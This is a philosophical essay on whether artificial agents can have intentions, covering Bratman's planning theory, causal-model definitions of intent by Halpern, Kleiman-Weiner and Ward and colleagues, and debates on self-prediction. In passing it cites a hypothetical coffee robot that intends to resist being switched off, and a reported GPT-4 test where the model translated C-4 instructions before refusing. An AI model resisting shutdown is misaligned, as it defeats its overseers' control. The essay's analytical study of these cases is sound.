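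As with Shoham's agent-oriented programs, calling part of a program an "intention" does not show that it is one, and even specialists use the word inconsistently. Simari and Parsons mention that in the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI program, people also use it for the ready-made plans available to the agent, but a plan that the agent might never adopt is not an intention in Bratman's sense.

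We should therefore check what the data structure does. A bold Tileworld agent's stored route controls its movements and resists reconsideration, but doesn't prompt it to look for means or exclude other intentions. Many other BDI programs are weak at reasoning about means. *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, by Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues, notes that the most common BDI architectures do no planning, which seriously limits how they cope with unforeseen events. If the lift broke down and the library contained no recipe for this, such an agent might do no better than the table program. The paper's solution is to connect a BDI agent to a separate planning program. In a full implementation of Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design, a stored plan would play all four roles.

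The structure need not be separate from the agent's beliefs and desires, either. Some philosophers hold that human intentions consist of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks that whether they are right hardly matters for designing artificial agents, because intentions have a distinct role in the architecture either way. If they are right about people, a program could also have intentions without storing them separately, as long as its beliefs and desires together played the same role.

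A more serious objection is that Bratman describes intending through norms as well as regularities. Someone who intends both to play basketball and to finish her paper, knowing that she can't do both, is irrational. If a program's filter lets through two incompatible plans, we are more likely to call the filter faulty than to call the program irrational. On this view, the program behaves as a rational planner would but doesn't follow the norms itself.

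This objection is stronger against some programs than others. If a program's filter prevents it from storing incompatible plans, consistency may be only a fact about how it works. If the program can detect a conflict between two of its plans, treat it as a problem and revise one of them, it is at least using consistency as a standard for correcting itself. It may not be able to reflect on why consistency matters, but young children probably can't either, and they seem to intend things. Anyone who denies that a program like this intends to deliver the parcel probably needs a different objection, for example that nothing in the program is really about parcels.

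## Aiming at an outcome and merely foreseeing it

A robot that takes a parcel to the third floor also drains its battery. It may predict the drain as accurately as the delivery, and its plan will bring about both, but it does not go upstairs in order to drain the battery. A stored plan specifies what an agent will do, but not necessarily which consequences it is acting for. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which follows Bratman and Cohen and Levesque, includes the condition that agents need not intend every side effect they expect. It is hard to see how a decision-theoretic agent could meet this condition, because its expected utility combines all the consequences of an option in a single number.

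### Two bombers who make the same decision

Bratman's standard example, which van Hees and Roy take from his 1987 book, concerns two pilots who both want to weaken an enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that this will also kill the children in a school next door, but their deaths play no part in how he expects to weaken the enemy. According to Bratman, Terror Bomber intends to kill the children and Strategic Bomber does not, though one can accept this and still condemn both raids.

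Suppose one bomb dropped on one spot destroys both buildings. Each pilot can bomb or not bomb, and each chooses to bomb. In van Hees and Roy's model, they have the same action intention and face the same outcomes. The three readings of "whatever the agent decides to do" don't distinguish them either, because both have calculated the same plan, will carry it out, and may have stored the same instruction.

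Bratman solves this by asking what each pilot would do if someone had moved the children far away from the plant. Van Hees and Roy build this into the decision tree by adding a chance point at the start, which determines whether there are children in the school. Each pilot now has to plan for both cases. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb in either case, while Terror Bomber plans to bomb only if the children are there. The children are in fact there, so both pilots bomb, but they follow different plans. The larger tree can also represent an autonomous effect, since a court may be more likely to prosecute a pilot for war crimes if he meant to kill the children.

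Van Hees and Roy admit that the right way to extend the tree may be hard to find. Suppose the gun crews who defend the plant are off duty only during school hours. The plant is then well defended whenever the school is empty, so Strategic Bomber will also bomb only if the children are there. He has the same plan as Terror Bomber without the same aim. The test fails here because emptying the school changes more than whether children die. We need a way to vary only that outcome.

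### Guaranteeing an outcome in a causal model

Causal models provide a way to distinguish aiming at an outcome from merely foreseeing it. A causal model consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. We can set a variable to any value, overriding its usual causes, and calculate what follows.

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) use such models to define intention for agents that maximise expected utility. Their definition for acts is close to the decision definition. An agent intended its act if it had an alternative and none had a higher expected utility. They require more for outcomes, where an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would not have performed the act had the act made no difference to that outcome.

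In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and going to jail is worth −200. He doesn't care about Sibella. Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both of them and carries a 10% risk of jail, so that planting it is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting the bomb would be worth 100, so Louis wouldn't plant it. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 0, so he still would. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

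Now suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If only one of them were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant it. The simple test therefore implies that he intends neither death, although he is trying to bring about both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by allowing the test to guarantee several outcomes together. With both deaths guaranteed, not planting the bomb is worth 100, so he would not plant it, and the test implies that he intends both deaths.

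Whether an agent intended an outcome can also depend on which alternatives we compare its action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine an agent who can save Tom and Jim, save only George, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. Each life saved is worth 10 to him, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and the trouble of saving anyone subtracts 1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he did not intend to spare his shoes, since doing nothing would have spared them too. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he did intend to spare them, because he would have saved those two, for a value of 19, if his shoes had been guaranteed to survive.

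Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the alternatives we use the *reference set* and suggest that it may include whatever society regards as the moral choice. This makes sense for judging blame, but less so if intention is supposed to be a fact about the agent, because the agent compared all three options and our choice of reference set doesn't change that comparison.

### Ward and colleagues' definition

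*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this approach by defining the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from intentions for the future. In the first, informal version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an act if some other act would be just as good if the outcome were guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

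In the full definition the agent chooses a policy π, a rule that specifies a decision for whatever the agent may observe. A *setting* specifies all the chance factors outside the agent's control, such as how a coin will land. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if three conditions hold:

- O belongs to some set of variables Y. For each variable in Y there is a set of settings in which we hold it fixed, and those for O include e. W stands for all these sets of settings together.
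- For some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, E(π) ≤ E(π̂, with Y fixed in W as under π).
- The inequality no longer holds if we remove any variables from Y or any settings from W.

The left side of the inequality is the expected utility of the policy the agent chose. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative, except that the variables in Y take the values they would have had under the chosen policy. If the right side is at least as large, the agent has no reason to prefer its chosen policy once the alternative also yields those outcomes.

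Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the insurance pays $100,000, the garage is worth $60,000 to Bob, and he is a little sorry about the car, which we can count as a $5,000 loss. Burning the garage is then worth $100,000 − $60,000 − $5,000 = $35,000 to him. The alternative is not to burn it, and nothing else depends on chance.

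| Guaranteed without the fire | Value of not burning | At least 35? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Insurance payment | 100 | Yes |
| Destruction of the car | −5 | No |
| Both | 95 | Yes |

Bob intends to collect the insurance, since guaranteeing the payment is enough to make not burning the garage at least as good as burning it. Guaranteeing only the destruction of the car is not enough. The last row shows why the definition needs the third condition, minimality. The payment and the destruction of the car together also satisfy the inequality, but minimality rules out this set because the payment alone is sufficient. Without minimality, Bob would intend both, and every other side effect would also count as intended, since we could always add it to a set that already satisfied the inequality.

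A consequence can also be welcome without being intended. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 50 to him. Burning the garage is then worth 100 + 50 − 60 = 90. With the payment guaranteed, not burning is worth 100, so the payment is still sufficient on its own and Bob does not intend to destroy the car. If the loss of the car is worth 70, burning is worth 110, and guaranteeing only the payment or only the car's destruction doesn't stop him. Guaranteeing both makes not burning worth 170, so he intends both. The result changes when the car's destruction is worth more than 60, because Bob would then burn down his own garage for that alone. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, though people may not draw it so sharply.

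### Means, beliefs and causal paths

Under the definition, an agent also intends the steps it takes towards its goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. It must acquire beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If the result of any step were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them.

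Under this definition, Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths if they cause the population to believe that the children are dead, even though he needs only the belief. Guaranteeing either the deaths or the belief without the raid would give him what he wants, so he intends both. Guaranteeing the deaths would not help Strategic Bomber, because the plant would still be standing. The gun crews' timetable makes no difference, since we now fix the deaths directly instead of emptying the school.

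Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If Bob were indifferent to Alice's car and its destruction affected nothing he cared about, there would be no such path, and we could rule out an intention to destroy it without knowing his probabilities or utilities. Whenever such a path exists, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes the outcome intended, but the actual ones may not. In the table, for example, the car affects Bob's utility, but he doesn't intend to destroy it.

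The model has to represent the world as the agent believes it to be. In a much-discussed philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him becomes so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. In the man's own model, running over the pedestrian would not kill his uncle.

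Ward and colleagues capture what they call direct intent, which requires that the agent wants the outcome, at least as a means. Lawyers sometimes use a broader notion that includes indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. If someone blew up a plane to collect the insurance, the passengers' deaths would count as indirectly intended. So a court could find that Strategic Bomber indirectly intended the deaths his bombing causes without disagreeing with Bratman about his aim.

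### Outcomes the agent cannot guarantee

Under Van Hees and Roy's postulates, an agent can't intend an outcome it can't guarantee, such as a bull's-eye or the 200 that follows tails in the second version of the coin tree. The settings in Ward and colleagues' definition remove this restriction.

In that version, the best plan is worth 150, and the alternative is to take 40 immediately. If we guarantee the 200 in the setting where the coin would land tails, taking the 40 is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 200 = 120, which is still less than 150. If we also guarantee the 100 in the heads setting, taking the 40 is worth 150, the same as the best plan. The guarantee must therefore cover both settings, so the agent intentionally causes a payoff of 200 when the coin lands tails, even though it couldn't make the coin land that way.

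The same reasoning applies to someone who buys a lottery ticket because the expected winnings exceed the price. If she wins, she has intentionally caused her win, because without the prospect of winning she would have had no reason to buy the ticket. This claim sounds much better if it means that she bought the ticket with the aim of winning than if it means that she intended beforehand to be a winner.

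Bratman's example of a player with two linked video games shows the same difference. She has a 0.16 chance of hitting only the first target and the same chance of hitting only the second. If we guarantee her the hits on the first target that playing would have given her, not playing is worth 0.16 of the reward and playing is worth 0.32. If we also guarantee the hits on the second target in the same way, the two options are worth the same. So on Ward and colleagues' definition, she intentionally causes whichever hit she gets. Bratman can agree that she hits that target intentionally, but not that she intended to hit that one in particular. His reason was the consistency norm. Ward and colleagues' definition has no such norm, because it concerns what the agent aims at and not what it has settled on doing.

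Distinguishing between settings also excludes lucky outcomes from what an agent intends. Ward and colleagues consider a recommender system that tries to maximise how long a user watches. Suppose the user falls asleep with the app running 10% of the time, and otherwise watches only if the content is appealing. Appealing content is then watched in every setting, and dull content only when the user is asleep. To make dull content just as good, we need only guarantee watching in the other 90% of cases. By minimality, the system does not intentionally cause the watching that happens during sleep.

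Ward and colleagues argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get such cases backwards. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending to *bring about* an outcome, which requires the outcome to be the best one possible under the agent's policy. If the system gets the most utility when the user watches while asleep, that is the only kind of watching it intends to bring about, even though it cannot make the user fall asleep.

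### Inferring the aim from behaviour

Applying the definition directly requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that an observer can use without knowing what the system values. They represent a system by a function that specifies which policy it would adopt under each possible change to its environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if it would adopt a different policy once that outcome, perhaps together with others, was guaranteed. The minimality condition applies as before.

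Their Theorem 14 gives conditions under which the behavioural and subjective versions agree. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it adopts a policy with maximal expected utility under every intervention in the model. It must also choose its policy over the alternative only if that policy is strictly better. This second condition deals with ties. If Bob would be indifferent about burning his garage once the insurance payment was guaranteed, the subjective version would count the payment as intended. But if he then burned the garage anyway out of habit, his behaviour would not change, so the behavioural version would not count the payment as intended.

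These are strong conditions, and a system can fail them because of features that Bratman associates with intention. Suppose the planner is already in the east corridor when we tell it that a courier has delivered an identical parcel. If this is not one of the events that make it reconsider, it carries on. An observer might conclude that it was not trying to get a parcel to the office, when it was simply committed to its plan. To avoid this mistake, we have to guarantee the delivery before the robot chooses its plan.

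### Early tests on game agents and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural test to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. An agent trained on levels with the coin in its usual place, at the right-hand end, seemed to be pursuing the coin, but it still ran to the end when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin made no difference to the agent's policy, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in various places, changed course to collect the coin instead of heading for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent intended to get the coin.

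The experiments are good evidence that two agents can behave alike in training and have different aims. But the negative result shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. It could still have been one of several reasons that were sufficient only together, and Ward and colleagues say that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by adding a sentence to a prompt and checking whether the meaning of the answer changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

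In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the question already mentioned a banana, it approved of the choice rather than hinting. When the question mentioned an apple, it still steered the user towards bananas. The apple case makes this a better test than the ambulance experiment, because it shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to any additional words. In a variation, the prompt specified that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 tried to elicit "monkey" first and, once the user had said it, turned to "banana", as one would expect if it was treating the first word as a means to the second.

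The last case is a problem for the test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user, since it refused once the user already knew.

This looks like the wrong answer, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. It would then resemble the man who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and the test would be wrong because it used the wrong causal model. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along and, when the user mentioned C-4, given more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they think, it may really have intended to instruct the user.

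The second explanation seems to give the test too much credit. If the added sentence changed GPT-4's priorities, its refusal is little evidence of what it was aiming at before. In a causal model we can fix what the user knows and leave everything else alone, but adding a sentence to a prompt also changes the wording, and a language model may respond to the wording itself. The same doubt applies to the ambulance case. All these tests were single exchanges with one model, so they are more useful as illustrations of how to look for aims in a language model than as evidence of what GPT-4's aims were.

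### Intention in Markov decision processes

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, developed a different method for agents in Markov decision processes, which Cano Córdoba reworked in his 2025 thesis. The method measures how close the agent's policy comes to making an outcome as likely as possible, rather than testing what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed.

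Let Pmax and Pmin be the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the outcome that any reasonable policy could achieve from the current state, and let P be the probability under the agent's own policy. The agent's *agency* is Pmax − Pmin, and its *intention quotient* is

(P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin).

Suppose a car could make the probability of hitting a pedestrian as high as 0.9 or as low as 0.1, and its own policy makes it 0.7. Its agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. A high quotient is evidence of intention only if agency is also high, because a collision is weak evidence of a car's aims if the car could do almost nothing to avoid it. The method therefore gives more weight to states with more agency when it averages over several states.

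Cano Córdoba tests this on a simulated collision in which a parked truck hides the pedestrian and a puddle makes the road slippery. Along the car's actual path, its intention quotient was 0.73, but its agency was 0.18, below the 0.5 he required for a verdict. He then generated similar scenarios, such as ones with a drier road, a clearer view or a less cautious pedestrian. Across 21 scenarios, including the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and agency reached 0.50, so the method found evidence of an intention to hit the pedestrian.

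He compared three driving programs. The one he had designed to hit the pedestrian when it got the chance scored 0.86, a cautious one scored 0.14, and a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, with the result still inconclusive after 100 scenarios. These scores match how he built the programs, but he chose the thresholds himself and notes that a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements.

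The quotient is useful for distinguishing a driver who tries to hit someone from one who tries not to, but much less useful for distinguishing aims from foreseen side effects. Both of Bratman's pilots make the children's deaths certain when they could have made them impossible, so both have an agency of 1 and an intention quotient of 1. Adding the case where the school is empty doesn't help, because no policy can kill children who aren't there, so agency is 0 and the case has no weight in the average. We would need a scenario in which the pilots' aims require different acts, such as one where the school is several miles from the plant. Strategic Bomber would then bomb the plant and leave the children alive, although he could have killed them. Cano Córdoba's method lets a human expert propose such scenarios, but the expert has to think of the right one.

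He also acknowledges that the method ignores beliefs. A car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 would appear to be speeding intentionally in slow areas, even if it was trying to drive at the limit. He thinks this is acceptable in an inquiry into responsibility, because the car behaves the same as one that speeds on purpose. He may be right about responsibility, but we can't use the quotient to tell which of the two cars we have.

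### An aim without a plan

Ward and colleagues' definition requires no stored plan. Suppose we tell the recalculator, before it sets off, that a courier will deliver the parcel anyway. If it values nothing else about the trip, it will stay where it is. So when no courier is coming and it sets off, its aim is to get the parcel delivered. On Bratman's theory, it still has no intention to deliver the parcel later. Both can be right, since Ward and colleagues' definition concerns the aim of a present choice and Bratman's theory concerns a commitment about the future.

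Ward and colleagues claim that their account captures commitment, since an agent that chooses a policy has committed its future decisions. But a policy can specify later acts and still leave the agent free to choose again, as the recalculator does at every step.

An easier objection is that the behavioural version applies to too much. A thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room, but would leave it off if a stove were certain to warm the room anyway. By the behavioural test, it turns on the heating with the intention of warming the room. Ward and colleagues accept that, by their test, any system that adapts to interventions may count as having intentions, and that this covers a very broad range. They reply that ascribing intentions is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent that maximises utility.

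How much this reply helps depends on the model. If the only variables are the heating and the temperature of the room, the thermostat is as rational as it could be. It does worse if we add variables such as a candle under its sensor or an open window. With the candle there, it leaves the heating off while the room freezes, and with the window open, it keeps the heating on while the warm air escapes. A person who wanted a warm room would move the candle and shut the window. The reply therefore works against the thermostat only if we require a fairly rich model, and Ward and colleagues do not specify how rich.

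Someone could also defend the thermostat by saying that the candle gives it a false belief about the temperature, and that it acts rationally given that belief. People also act on false beliefs, and we still think they have intentions. But this defence assumes that the thermostat has beliefs, and the behavioural test was supposed to identify its intentions without first settling whether it has any beliefs.

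## Whether intending requires belief and knowledge about one's own action

Someone who intends to take the nine o'clock train normally expects to be on it. Some philosophers think this expectation is part of intending. Others add that a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing in a way that an onlooker can't. If these philosophers are right, an artificial agent could have a stored plan and a definite aim but still lack intentions because it has no suitable belief about its own conduct.

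### From "I intend to" to "I will"

In its weak form, the claim is that nobody can intend to do something while believing that she won't do it. Mele used roughly this principle to explain why the toxin prize is so hard to win. In its strong form, the claim is that an intention is itself a kind of belief about what one is doing or is going to do. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya both defend versions of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, probably nobody thinks that an intention is only a belief, so defenders of the strong form have to say what else it involves.

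Ordinary speech gives some support to the strong form. People usually express an intention by saying "I'm going to take the train", which sounds like a statement about the future. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to take the train, but I might not" sounds odd, as it should if intending to do something includes believing that you will do it.

The strong form might also explain Bratman's norms. Someone who intends to play basketball and to finish her paper would believe she will do both, so if she knows there isn't time for both, her beliefs contradict each other. A traveller who believes he will fly on Sunday, and that he can't fly without getting to the airport, should believe he will get there. But he could meet this demand by concluding that somebody will drive him, without planning anything. Bratman objects that the theory has to explain why the traveller needs another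 intention and not just another belief.

On Velleman's early account, an intention is an expectation that makes itself true, because people want to know what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect to do. Bratman replied that this desire would give people a motive to do anything they expected to do, even mispronounce a word. Setiya, like Gilbert Harman in his later work, counts a belief about one's own action as an intention only if it can guide and motivate the action through practical thought. This avoids Bratman's objection, but it gives the belief much of the role that Bratman gives to plans.

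### The carbon-copy writer

Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies at once. He can't tell whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet, so he knows only that he is trying, but he may still be making ten copies intentionally.

If a man intends to make ten legible copies without believing that he will, then the strong form, which requires that belief, is false. The weak form requires only that he not believe he will fail, so it allows him to have the intention while he is unsure. Mele's version also requires that he not believe he will *probably* fail. If he thinks he has a 0.3 chance of making ten legible copies, it implies that he doesn't intend to make them. It also implies that a darts player who aims at the bull's-eye and usually misses doesn't intend to hit it.

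Harman and Velleman reply to cases like this that the agent intends only to try. But if the tenth sheet turns out blank, the man will think he has failed to do what he intended, even though he tried. The reply is even less convincing for someone who intends to post her bills on the way to work but knows she is forgetful. She may not even believe that she will try, because she may well forget about the bills.

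Followers of Anscombe, some of whom treat intending as already being under way in an action, can say that the man does know he is making ten copies. He can be making them even if his first attempt fails, just as someone can be crossing a road and never reach the other side. This answer is convincing if he can check the sheets and press again, but less so if he has only one attempt. It is hard to extend to the bills, because the forgetful woman has to believe something about what she will do later.

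Setiya has suggested a more modest claim, that forming an intention makes an agent more confident that it will act. This version suits decision-theoretic agents, which have probabilities and not just yes-or-no beliefs. If the man's probability for making ten copies rises from 0 to 0.3 when he decides to make them, his decision has made him more confident of success, even though he still expects to fail. But intending must involve more than a rise in probability. Accepting a lift from a reckless driver raises a passenger's probability of having an accident, but she doesn't intend to have one.

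### Knowing what one is doing without looking

A woman looking in a cupboard for her suitcase knows what she is doing without having to infer it from her movements, as an onlooker would. Anscombe called this *practical knowledge*. She knows what she is doing because she is doing it on purpose, and on Anscombe's view she wouldn't be doing it intentionally if she had no idea that she was doing it.

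Practical knowledge is not infallible. Someone writing with her eyes shut may not notice that her pen has run dry, and Anscombe rejected the idea that people really do whatever they think they are doing. Observation can also help, for example by showing the writer that the ink is flowing. But Anscombe claimed that the writer knows more than she could learn by observing or inferring from evidence.

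Grice objected that if deciding to do something includes coming to believe that one will do it, people form beliefs without sufficient evidence, which he called "licensed wishful thinking". He thought that people instead infer what they will do from what they have decided and what they know about their abilities. Harman and Velleman answer that when someone who knows her intentions are effective forms a new one, she immediately has good evidence that she will carry it out.

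This answer may permit too much. Suppose a man at the edge of a chasm has no evidence that he can jump it, but knows that he would succeed if he believed he would. By Harman and Velleman's standard, he may start believing that he will succeed, which looks more like faith than knowledge. Setiya's solution is that people are entitled to such beliefs about an action when they know how to do it. This covers the woman, who knows how to search a cupboard, but not the man, who has never jumped a chasm.

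### Can an agent predict the act it is choosing?

A decision-theoretic agent can assign probabilities to rain, coin tosses and other people's choices, but Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi argue that it should not assign them to the acts it is choosing between. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Their case relies on a link between probability and betting. An agent that would pay at most $90 for a bet with a prize of $200 has a *betting rate* of 90/200 = 0.45, which we would normally take to be the probability it assigns to winning. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument that we can't measure an agent's probabilities for its own acts this way.

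Suppose act A is worth $4 less to the agent than act B. If offered a bet on A that costs $10 and pays $15, the agent takes it and does A, because the $5 gain leaves it $1 better off than doing B. But it declines a bet that costs $4 and pays $6, because a $2 gain doesn't make up for the $4 difference. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, so an agent guided by its probability for A would treat them alike. This agent's willingness to bet depends instead on whether the winnings would make A its best option.

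Levi's argument uses bets to reach a stronger conclusion. Suppose an agent prefers act *a* to act *b*, and can bet on *a*.

1. An agent's probability for an act is its fair betting rate on that act.
2. The agent can choose *a* and the bet together. It prefers *a* anyway, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize.
3. Its betting rate on *a* is therefore 1, which makes it certain that it will do *a* and not *b*.
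4. If an agent is certain that it won't do something, that act is not one of its available options.
5. So *a* is the only available option, and the principle "choose the best option" has nothing to rule out.
6. But principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an available option.

Levi concludes that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its options. He explains in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that he never claimed that assigning them was incoherent in itself. An agent could assign them, but they would be useless for deciding what to do.

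Rabinowicz first objects to step 2. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might then fail to swerve. Likewise, an agent that isn't sure it will do *a* after betting on it shouldn't pay $10 for a bet that returns at most $10. Levi replies that the agent in his example chooses the act and the bet together, so it doesn't doubt that it will do *a*. This seems right, and an agent that did doubt it would not be choosing between the options Levi describes.

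Step 1 is easier to reject. Rabinowicz grants that the agent has no proper betting rate for its current options, since offering it a bet gives it a new reason to act. He concludes only that betting rates don't always measure probability. Bets on other events can have a similar problem, because someone offered a bet may suspect that the bookmaker knows something she doesn't.

Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could avoid the problem. The agent agrees to the price of a bet before it has any idea whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it. Suppose the bet pays $10 if the agent does A, and the agent's probability for A is 0.7. Buying is then worth $7 minus the price, and selling is worth the price minus $7. An agent that judges the deal by its worst case will agree only to a price of $7, which reveals its probability. The deal gives it no motive to do A or to avoid doing it. Rabinowicz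 admits that agents are rarely so completely uncertain about which side of a bet they will take, but an agent can have a probability for A even if we can't easily measure it.

Spohn also argues, more simply, that an agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is, so a probability for the act would serve no purpose. Rabinowicz answers that it could save effort by letting the agent spend less time on unattractive options that it is unlikely to choose anyway. This would be useful to a bounded agent. It resembles the filter in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design, except that it sets options aside because they are improbable, not because they conflict with a plan.

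Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that gaps in an agent's probabilities cause trouble throughout probability theory and spread to other propositions. If he has no probability for going to Iraq while he is choosing between holidays there and in Italy, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a probability for her worrying either. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. While Miss Marple paces the garden thinking about new evidence against the butler, she no longer has her old degree of confidence in his guilt and doesn't yet have a new one.

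Miss Marple's gap exists because thinking takes time, so a faster detective would have a shorter one. Liu and Price also give a reason that doesn't depend on how fast the agent thinks. Suppose a guest at breakfast is deciding whether to have toast, and the landlady asks whether he expects to order it. Normally, he can answer only by making up his mind. His phone might predict the order from his past breakfasts, but the phone isn't responsible for the choice. Liu and Price conclude that an agent can't predict its own choice while deliberating if "agent" means whatever takes responsibility for the decision, but that it can if "agent" means the guest and his phone together.

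### What the agent believes once it has decided

If Levi and Spohn are right, an agent can acquire a belief about which act it will perform only by deciding. We would expect it to acquire an intention at the same time, so one might identify the intention with the belief.

Frank Ramsey, who developed the first systematic theory of probability as degree of belief, kept intention separate from belief about one's own action. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) presents his view as follows: the agent first forms an intention, which then gives it evidence about what it will do. Jim Joyce follows Velleman in making the belief part of the intention. In Joyce's model, the agent's confidence that it will decide on A rises and falls during deliberation with how good A looks, and deliberation normally ends when the agent becomes certain what it will decide. Joyce argues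 that this is not wishful thinking, because such beliefs make themselves true.

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about the word "belief". Joyce accepts that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning, and that deliberating agents may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. Vavova, who discusses Hájek's arguments, similarly describes the disputed thesis as a claim about which evidence it is rational to take into account. Joyce could accept that claim while insisting that the probabilities exist.

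In a machine, however, the difference between Ramsey and Joyce could be a difference in design. An engineer could build a robot with one record that steers it and a separate record of where it is going, so that it would still go there if she deleted the second record. She could also use a single record for both purposes, so that deleting the robot's belief about where it was going would also delete what was steering it there.

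Timing doesn't reliably identify intentions about the future, because Levi lets agents predict their later choices. He infers from his thesis that choosing a whole plan at the start is not equivalent to choosing one step at a time. In the coin tree, an agent that chooses "go on, and after tails pick 100" as a single option is already deciding what to do after tails, so it shouldn't have a probability for adopting that plan until it has settled on a plan. An agent that is choosing only whether to go on can predict the later choice. Both agents may believe "after tails I will pick 100", but only the first believes it because it has decided to do so.

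### A forecaster and a chooser

Suppose the parcel robot has to tell the building's control system which corridor it will use before it sets off. Two designs could do this. The *forecaster* predicts its route from a log of its last 200 deliveries. It went east on 190 of them, so it reports "east, 95%". A separate part of its program chooses the route without using the forecast. The *chooser* compares the routes, stores "east", and uses that entry both to steer and to send the message.

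On most days the two programs send the robot the same way and report the same corridor. If a wet floor makes the east corridor slower, both programs pick west. The chooser reports "west", but the forecaster reports "east" because that is where it usually goes. The forecaster infers its action from observations of its own behavior, much as another robot with access to its log would.

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a similar attitude in a friend who has come into some money and says he will gamble it away. He agrees that other uses would be better, but explains that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He may well be right, but he is speculating about what will happen to the money when that is up to him.

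Suppose we add the state of the floor to the forecaster's log, and its reports of where it is about to go become correct 999 times in 1,000. The chooser's reports are correct only 990 times in 1,000 because its wheels sometimes slip. The forecaster's reports would then be more accurate, and it could even know where it was about to go, but its knowledge would still not be practical knowledge.

A forecaster that reports "east" and goes west should correct its forecast, while a chooser that reports "east" and drifts west should correct its steering. This is Anscombe's contrast between a mistake of judgement and a mistake of performance. Changing the chooser's entry also changes where the robot goes, as with the planner's stored plan, whereas changing the forecast changes only the message.

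For something like practical knowledge, a belief must help produce the act and must also come from considering what to do. If the forecaster were connected to the robot's motors so that the robot did whatever it predicted, it would meet only the first condition. Its predictions would make themselves true, as Velleman's expectations do. But if the robot had scraped the door frame on most logged trips, it would predict another scrape and steer into the frame, which is a version of Bratman's objection to Velleman. It would also go east merely because it usually goes east, which is the reasoning Joyce rejects.

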